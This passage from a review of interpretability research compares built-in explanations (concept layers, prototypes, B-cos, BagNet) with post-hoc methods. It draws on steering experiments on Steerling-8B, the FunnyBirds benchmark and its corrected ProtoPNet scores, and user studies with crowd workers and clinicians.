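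Named concepts also need checking. In Morishige's test, the strongest concept for "popular" had an activation of 0.98 and favoured the words "popular" and "famous". The strongest concept for "Python" had an activation of 0.75 and favoured programming terms such as "TypeInfo". Morishige suggests that the model may represent Python through the more abstract idea of type systems. The concept could also be a poor match, and the activation doesn't show which explanation is right.

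Steerling-8B therefore accounts for each logit exactly, but only part of that account is readable, possibly a small part. The team's metric counts unknown concepts, which makes it less strict than the team's own condition of coverage. The model already computes the known and unknown shares, and publishing them separately would show how large the readable part is.

### Turning concepts up and down

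If the concepts influence the output, changing one should change the text in a predictable way. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers, a technique called steering. Mistral Small then gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

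| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after the main stage of training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly works, but a prompt gave about the same overall result and better-written text. The prompt was tested on the model before its second stage, so the comparison may slightly favor steering.

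After the main stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. The model uses one set of parameters to detect a concept and another to contribute it to the output, and training had not connected the two. The researchers had to add the short training phases mentioned earlier, which rewarded the model for activating a concept when its vector was added. The improvement in steering is therefore partly a learned response and doesn't follow from the additive design.

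Suppressing a concept can also make some words more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept about publishing from the logits, the probability of words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept had been lowering their logits. Their final method subtracts only a concept's positive effects on the logits.

In Morishige's trial, turning a concept for tenant and landlord law up to 2.0 shifted advice about renting a flat from location and schools to unpaid rent and eviction. At 3.0 or more, the text collapsed into repeated words.

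These results partly answer an objection raised in a GreaterWrong forum discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*. The objection is that training activations to match human labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Adding a concept's vector does change the text, so the concepts have some causal effect. But a concept can affect the output when someone strengthens it and still matter little in an ordinary prediction, where unknown concepts and the residual may contribute most of the result.

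### Other language models with concept layers

CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, is an earlier attempt to combine named concepts with a side channel in a language model. According to Gao and colleagues, it tries to keep the two separate by using adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from the side channel, so that the model can't use the channel in place of the named concepts. The concept lists for its classification tasks are short. For a collection of news articles, they cover categories such as sport, business and technology. A person can check every concept on a list of that size, which nobody could do with 33,732 concepts, but such a short list would be useless for general text.

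Other designs do not need labels. Codebook Features, a 2024 method by Tamkin and colleagues, replaces a model's hidden states with combinations of a few vectors from a learned list. People then have to work out what each vector means, as they do with Steerling-8B's unknown concepts. Gao and colleagues note that the method's developers tested it only on fairly small models and a limited set of tasks.

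PRISM, a 2026 model by Ley and colleagues, applies prototypes to language. According to Madsen and colleagues, it makes each prediction from a few learned prototypes with non-negative weights, and each prototype is tied to a group of similar training examples. A reader would therefore judge a prototype by its examples, as in ProtoPNet, rather than by a name assigned in advance.

In 2025, members of the Guide Labs team helped build a concept layer for a language model of proteins, and in 2026 they helped build one for a model that predicts changes in single cells. According to Madsen and colleagues, PRISM and the protein and cell models are much smaller than Steerling-8B and have far fewer concepts. Their report doesn't compare Steerling-8B with any other concept-based model on a shared test, so it doesn't show whether Steerling-8B's long list of concepts explains more of a prediction than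 a short list or a set of prototypes would.

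## Built-in and post-hoc explanations in the same tests

The usual argument for built-in explanations is that they are more faithful than post-hoc ones. This is hard to test because the two kinds usually explain different networks, as they did in the SCOUTER and Sum-of-Parts comparisons, and one network may be easier to explain than the other. That difference may not matter to a hospital choosing a product, since it gets the network and the explanation together.

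Some tests also inherently favour one type of explanation. For example, a network that predicts by summing contributions will always pass a check that those contributions add up to its output.

Deletion tests avoid that problem, but they show the network images unlike any it was trained on. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on one ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and changing only what replaced the deleted pixels. The replacements included noise, a single colour and a local average. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, so researchers can unintentionally influence which method ranks first when they choose one.

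*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) points out another difficulty in comparing two networks. Doubling all of a network's class scores doesn't change its answers or its reasons, but it makes its probabilities more extreme, which changes its deletion curve.

### Birds with removable parts

The same three researchers had earlier built a dataset, *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), to get around these problems. It contains 50,500 rendered cartoon images of 50 invented bird species, 50,000 for training and 500 for testing. Each species is one of 2,592 possible combinations of beak (4 types), eyes (3), feet (4), tail (9) and wings (6). Backgrounds, lighting and viewpoint vary at random.

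Because the birds are computer models, the researchers can render the same picture without the beak instead of covering it with a black square. They also removed up to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so that the networks also learned from incomplete birds. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so all of them count as correct during training.

The drop in a species' score when a part disappears serves as that part's reference importance. An explanation should rank the parts in the same order. In this invented example, the explanation is a heat map:

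| Part | Drop in the score without it | Heat map's total over the part |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5 | 30 |
| Tail | 4 | 25 |
| Wings | 3 | 10 |
| Feet | 2 | 20 |
| Eyes | 1 | 5 |

The heat map reverses the order of the wings and the feet, so the rank correlation ρ is 0.9. FunnyBirds converts this into a *correctness* score of ½ + ½ρ, or 0.95. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

To put prototypes on the same scale, Hesse and colleagues take the box that ProtoPNet draws around each match. They fill it with the similarity multiplied by the prototype's weight for the species, then add up the values from the boxes over each part.

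FunnyBirds has two other main scores. *Completeness* measures whether the highlighted parts include everything needed for the answer and nothing irrelevant. *Contrastivity* uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, and checks whether the explanation for each species highlights the parts that belong to it. Guessing would score 0.5 here too.

### How the networks scored

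Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation. Four of the networks had built-in explanations. BagNet scores small patches separately and adds up the results. X-DNN is an ordinary network without the constant terms in its layers, so integrated gradients can be calculated exactly and with little computation. A B-cos network, introduced in *B-cos Networks* (2022), reduces to a single set of weights for each image, and its units respond strongly only when their weights point in nearly the same direction as their input. ProtoPNet is the only one of the four that assigns parts of the image to learned units.

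| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet, as first published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 with integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
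| VGG16 with Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer with Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

VGG16 is an older image network, and Chefer LRP is a post-hoc method for transformers. LIME's published mean of about 0.3 is misleadingly low because Hesse and colleagues entered zeros for two of its three scores. They could not compute those scores because LIME marked each pixel only as important or not.

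BagNet came first overall, but the other built-in designs had no clear advantage. B-cos beat integrated gradients on a ResNet-50 by 0.01, while changing the backbone from ResNet-50 to VGG16 raised Grad-CAM's mean by 0.17. The choice of backbone can therefore matter more than whether the explanation is built in.

BagNet also suits this test unusually well. The reference importances come from removing one part at a time, which assumes that parts contribute separately, and BagNet processes small patches separately. The test isn't suited to parts that matter only in combination, which is the case You and colleagues designed their groups for.

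Hesse and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that there may be no single correct way to turn an explanation into part scores, that readers should compare different types of explanation only with caution, and that cartoon birds don't represent natural images. They also doubt that one number is enough to rank methods.

### An error in ProtoPNet's scores

ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 should have looked suspicious, because it corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, which means that the parts its explanation ranked highest tended to matter least. The odd similarity judgements and badly placed boxes that Hesse and colleagues blamed for ProtoPNet's poor scores are real faults, but they were not the main cause.

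Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code. Fixing it raised correctness to 0.75 and contrastivity to 0.56. They then replaced the boxes with ProtoPNet's underlying similarity maps, because a box can cover nearly the whole bird even when the similarity is concentrated in one place. In one example, the boxes gave the eyes an importance of 333, and the maps gave them 0.

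| ProtoPNet's explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, original code | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Boxes, corrected code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Similarity maps, corrected code | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.83 is higher than the best score in the original comparison, 0.79. This moves it from last place to first on the measure closest to faithfulness. The 2023 result was caused by a bug, so it is not evidence against prototypes.

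The corrected result is still mixed. Contrastivity remains low, so the explanation is much better at ranking a bird's parts than at showing which parts belong to which species. Correctness also depended on the backbone. In Opłatek and colleagues' earlier reimplementation, it was 0.73 with a ResNet-50 but 0.48 and 0.49 with two other backbones, no better than a random order. ProtoPNet users also normally see the boxes, which score lower than the maps.

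Hesse and colleagues also checked whether the patches ProtoPNet matches show the same thing, which is similar to what prototype purity measures. Of 1,000 patches, 510 touched the same body part as their prototype. About 26% touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five. These counts also use the boxes, so some of the mismatch may come from how the boxes are drawn.

Later work has extended the benchmark for prototype networks. *Tell me why* (2025) adapted the consistency and stability scores to the rendered birds, whose parts are known exactly. *ProtoQuant* (2026) had the best results among the prototype networks in its comparison, but that result doesn't show how it would do against a post-hoc method.

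### From cartoons to photographs

In a 2024 study, Hesse and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet. They divided each photograph into patches, deleted one at a time, and compared the drops in the class score with the explanation's totals for the patches. The comparison uses only the order of the drops, so doubling all the scores does not change the result. Before the test, they trained each network further on photographs, half of them with one random patch missing, so that it had already been trained on images with deletions.

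After the extra training, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0% on photographs missing their most damaging patch, and from 76.1% to 76.9% on whole photographs. Much of the accuracy lost in an ordinary deletion test may therefore come from the altered picture being unlike the training images rather than from the missing information.

Across 23 attribution methods, the built-in explanations of BagNet and B-cos were more correct than post-hoc explanations of standard networks. This is the strongest evidence for built-in explanations on natural photographs. Hesse and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy and the quality of explanations. B-cos lost little accuracy, reaching 75.8% against 76.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The Sum-of-Parts comparison suggests that BagNet loses much more. As in FunnyBirds, the test removes one thing at a time, so it cannot measure how well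 an explanation accounts for combinations.

These results still compare different networks. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) comes closer to separating the explanation from the network by applying integrated gradients to both B-cos and ordinary networks. It measured localisation, meaning whether the explanation for a class falls on the part of a picture that shows it. The built-in explanations of B-cos networks localised better than integrated gradients did on either kind of network. Because they did better even on the same B-cos network, their advantage can't be entirely due to that network being easier to explain. The best B-cos network reached 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

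*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) also compares explanations on one network. Its method makes an already trained classifier explain itself by adding parameter changes learned from another, self-explaining network. On photographs of cars, the resulting explanations scored 0.493 on insertion, against 0.353 for a version of SHAP applied to the same network. Both scored 0.148 on deletion. Across nine datasets, the explanations matched or beat the SHAP reference in 31 of 36 comparisons, and each needed one run of the network instead of 500. But a network that outputs an explanation alongside its prediction may not use that explanation to predict, so this result provides little evidence about designs that predict through an assignment.

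### Whether people can spot a wrong prediction

An explanation can be faithful but useless to its reader. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, which comprised 19 studies with 950 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 in each. They compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They mainly used the standard collection of bird photographs, because few participants could name the species themselves, and they also hid the species' names.

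In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column of the table covers photographs that the network had classified correctly.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Gap (points) | Correct species picked from four (%) |
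|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 33.8 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best at making them doubt wrong predictions more than right ones, though participants varied widely and the networks also differed. Grad-CAM was clearly best in the distinction task.

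Grad-CAM's lead there is less useful than it looks. When the network was wrong, participants picked the correct species from the Grad-CAM maps only 26.4% of the time, close to guessing, but they identified the species the network had chosen 53.6% of the time. The maps seem to show people which species the network chose, which helps only if the network is right. Kim and colleagues didn't run this harder version for the prototype networks.

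BagNet's heat maps explain its predictions exactly, but they gave participants little help. The network predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the reddest of four maps to identify its prediction. They did this 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the maps for the leading classes look too similar.

The prototype networks' problem was instead that their similarity scores did not match people's ratings. When participants rated how similar each prototype was to its matching patch, their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), and the correlations for ProtoPNet were negative but not statistically significant. These results extend Hoffmann and colleagues' examples of odd matches to unaltered photographs.

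*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE doesn't show prototypes as the networks use them. HIVE hides the similarity scores and splits the prototypes by class, and it asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people tend to disagree. The objection is fair, but the full explanations are hard to use. ProtoTree's decision process, which has up to ten steps, overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues showed participants only the last two decisions. Even with simplified explanations, the ProtoPNet study took an average of 13.6 minutes, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM.

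Participants still wanted explanations, and would switch to a network without them only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. By that standard, most participants would find Sum-of-Parts' 17-point loss of accuracy on photographs too large.

### Clinicians and other users

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, whose work resembles the task. The participants estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with the network's estimate, and finally with its explanation as well. The explanation showed regions of the new image beside similar regions from training images of known age. Nicolson and colleagues had simplified the network so that four prototypes covered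 80% of its reasoning on average, instead of 42%.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not statistically significant. Six clinicians improved by up to 7.1 days when they saw the explanations, and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who would benefit. One participant wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

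Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The individual changes are compatible with a true average effect anywhere from about four and a half days better to nearly two days worse. Everyone also followed the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The network alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. Nobody saw a post-hoc explanation, so the study doesn't show whether a heat map would have helped more.

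Evidence on post-hoc explanations in medicine is just as mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists working with an AI system 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions in X-rays. The paper argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the system's reasoning, since human experts' explanations often don't reproduce their own reasoning either.

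*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians and reports less encouraging cases. In one, 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI system's predictions and to 88.5% with heat maps added, but the further gain was not significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when given predictions and Grad-CAM maps.

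The review concludes that explanations based on examples or concepts have more consistent benefits than heat maps, but these categories are not limited to built-in methods such as prototypes and concept bottlenecks. The review's strongest study of example-based explanations, with 118 participants, used counterfactuals, which are altered images that would change the prediction. These are post-hoc because a separate image generator produces them. Only two of the 51 studies used ProtoPNet and two used concept bottlenecks. The form of the explanation may be what matters to clinicians, whether or not it is built in.

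Neither built-in nor post-hoc explanations reliably protect people from wrong predictions. In one small study in the review, prototypes and concept scores made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. In another, ten clinicians followed the AI system 86% of the time regardless of which explanation they saw, although the cases included deliberate errors. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because they included so few clinicians.

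In *ProtoSSL* (2026), seven final-year medical students judged prototypes for reading electrocardiograms without knowing which network had produced them. They preferred prototypes learned without diagnostic labels to those learned directly from diagnoses, and networks that classified better didn't always produce prototypes the students liked.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people watching an AI agent drive a simulated racing car, one shown prototypes and the other given no explanation. Prototypes helped people anticipate the agent's failures but didn't make them more confident overall. Neither group saw heat maps, so this study also doesn't show how prototypes compare with them.

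Combining the two kinds of explanation may work better than using either alone. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw named concepts and could correct them reached 75% accuracy, and those who also saw heat maps reached 81.7%, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Letting people correct the concepts didn't significantly improve accuracy and could lead them to trust the system too much.

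### Ordinary networks read as prototype networks

The distinction between built-in and post-hoc explanations is also less sharp than the debate suggests. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) proves that a standard image network already has the form of a prototype network. The standard network averages the cells of its feature map and multiplies the average by each class's weights. Multiplying each cell by the weights first and then averaging gives the same result. For example, if multiplying two cells by the "sparrow" weights gives 4 and 2, the sparrow score is 3 either way. The weights can therefore count as the sparrow prototype, and the products as its similarity to each cell.

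Class weights are poor prototypes. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine between each prototype and the features of images. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For birds, the average cosine between a class's weights and the features of its own images was only 0.51. The weights for sparrows only have to separate sparrows from other birds, so they need not be similar to the features of any sparrow image.

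Boubekki and Clemmensen's remedy, which Gautam and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the trained backbone and replaces the last layer. K-means clustering finds a few centres among the training images of each class, and a new image gets the class of its nearest centre. Boubekki and Clemmensen also extend the method to parts of images by assigning each cell of an image to its nearest centre and choosing the class with the most cells.

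| Classifier for birds | Accuracy (%) | Cosine with images of its own class | Cosine with other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.1 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| K-means on whole images | 78.6 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| ProtoPNet | 66.4 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| K-means on cells | 75.2 | – | – |
| K-means on cells, with earlier layers | 52.8 | – | – |

ProtoPNet's cosine similarities are almost as high for the wrong species as for the right one, so high values don't show that its prototypes are good. Nearly everything in its feature space points in the same direction, and ProtoPNet compares distances rather than angles.

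The whole-image version loses only half a point of accuracy, much less than most built-in designs. Using cells lowers accuracy by about four points, and including earlier layers, which gives more detailed maps, lowers it by 26.

The k-means explanation is built into the new classifier, since the nearest centre decides the answer. It is post-hoc for the original network. Boubekki and Clemmensen report the accuracy of both classifiers but not how often they agree, and two classifiers that are each right about 79% of the time can still disagree on many images.

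They conclude that image networks are not inherently black boxes. Their proof doesn't support this, because it rearranges only the last step and leaves the backbone as opaque as before. If almost any standard image network counts as self-explaining, the form of the final sum guarantees very little.

Other methods leave the network unchanged and add the same kind of explanation after training. *EPIC* (2025) produces prototype explanations for already trained classifiers. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, run k-means on several layers of a trained network and describe each image by the sequence of clusters it passes through. They tested this on a network trained with a planted shortcut, a red patch on most pictures of cats and a blue one on most pictures of dogs. One path contained 4,578 images, 4,576 of which had a blue patch, so the clusters revealed the shortcut even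 though the network had never used them to make predictions.

On a task with photographs of faces, a separate model given only the cluster path reproduced the network's answer 90% of the time. Rudin uses the same rate of agreement in her objection to post-hoc explanations, and that objection applies directly here.

### Which questions have an answer

The best built-in designs did better than post-hoc methods at ranking how much each region mattered. On ImageNet, BagNet and B-cos beat post-hoc explanations of standard networks, and B-cos also beat integrated gradients applied to the B-cos network itself. ProtoPNet's corrected score on the rendered birds is high with only one backbone. Post-hoc methods did at least as well at showing which evidence belongs to which class. Integrated gradients on a ResNet-50 scored 0.98, just behind BagNet and far ahead of ProtoPNet.

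Prototypes and named concepts can show what kind of thing the network found, which a heat map cannot, but people often don't see the resemblance that the network measures. Neither built-in nor post-hoc explanations have reliably helped users decide whether to believe a particular prediction, which is the question they care about most.

It is still unclear whether learned groups make explanations more faithful. BagNet, B-cos and X-DNN have no learned groups, and the 24 FunnyBirds combinations don't include self-explaining neural networks, SCOUTER or Sum-of-Parts. A direct test would involve training one network that predicts through its groups, applying several post-hoc methods to that same network, and removing single parts and combinations of parts from images like those it was trained on. It would also need deliberately bad explanations, since the usual tests for graph networks missed many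 that Azzolin and colleagues planted.
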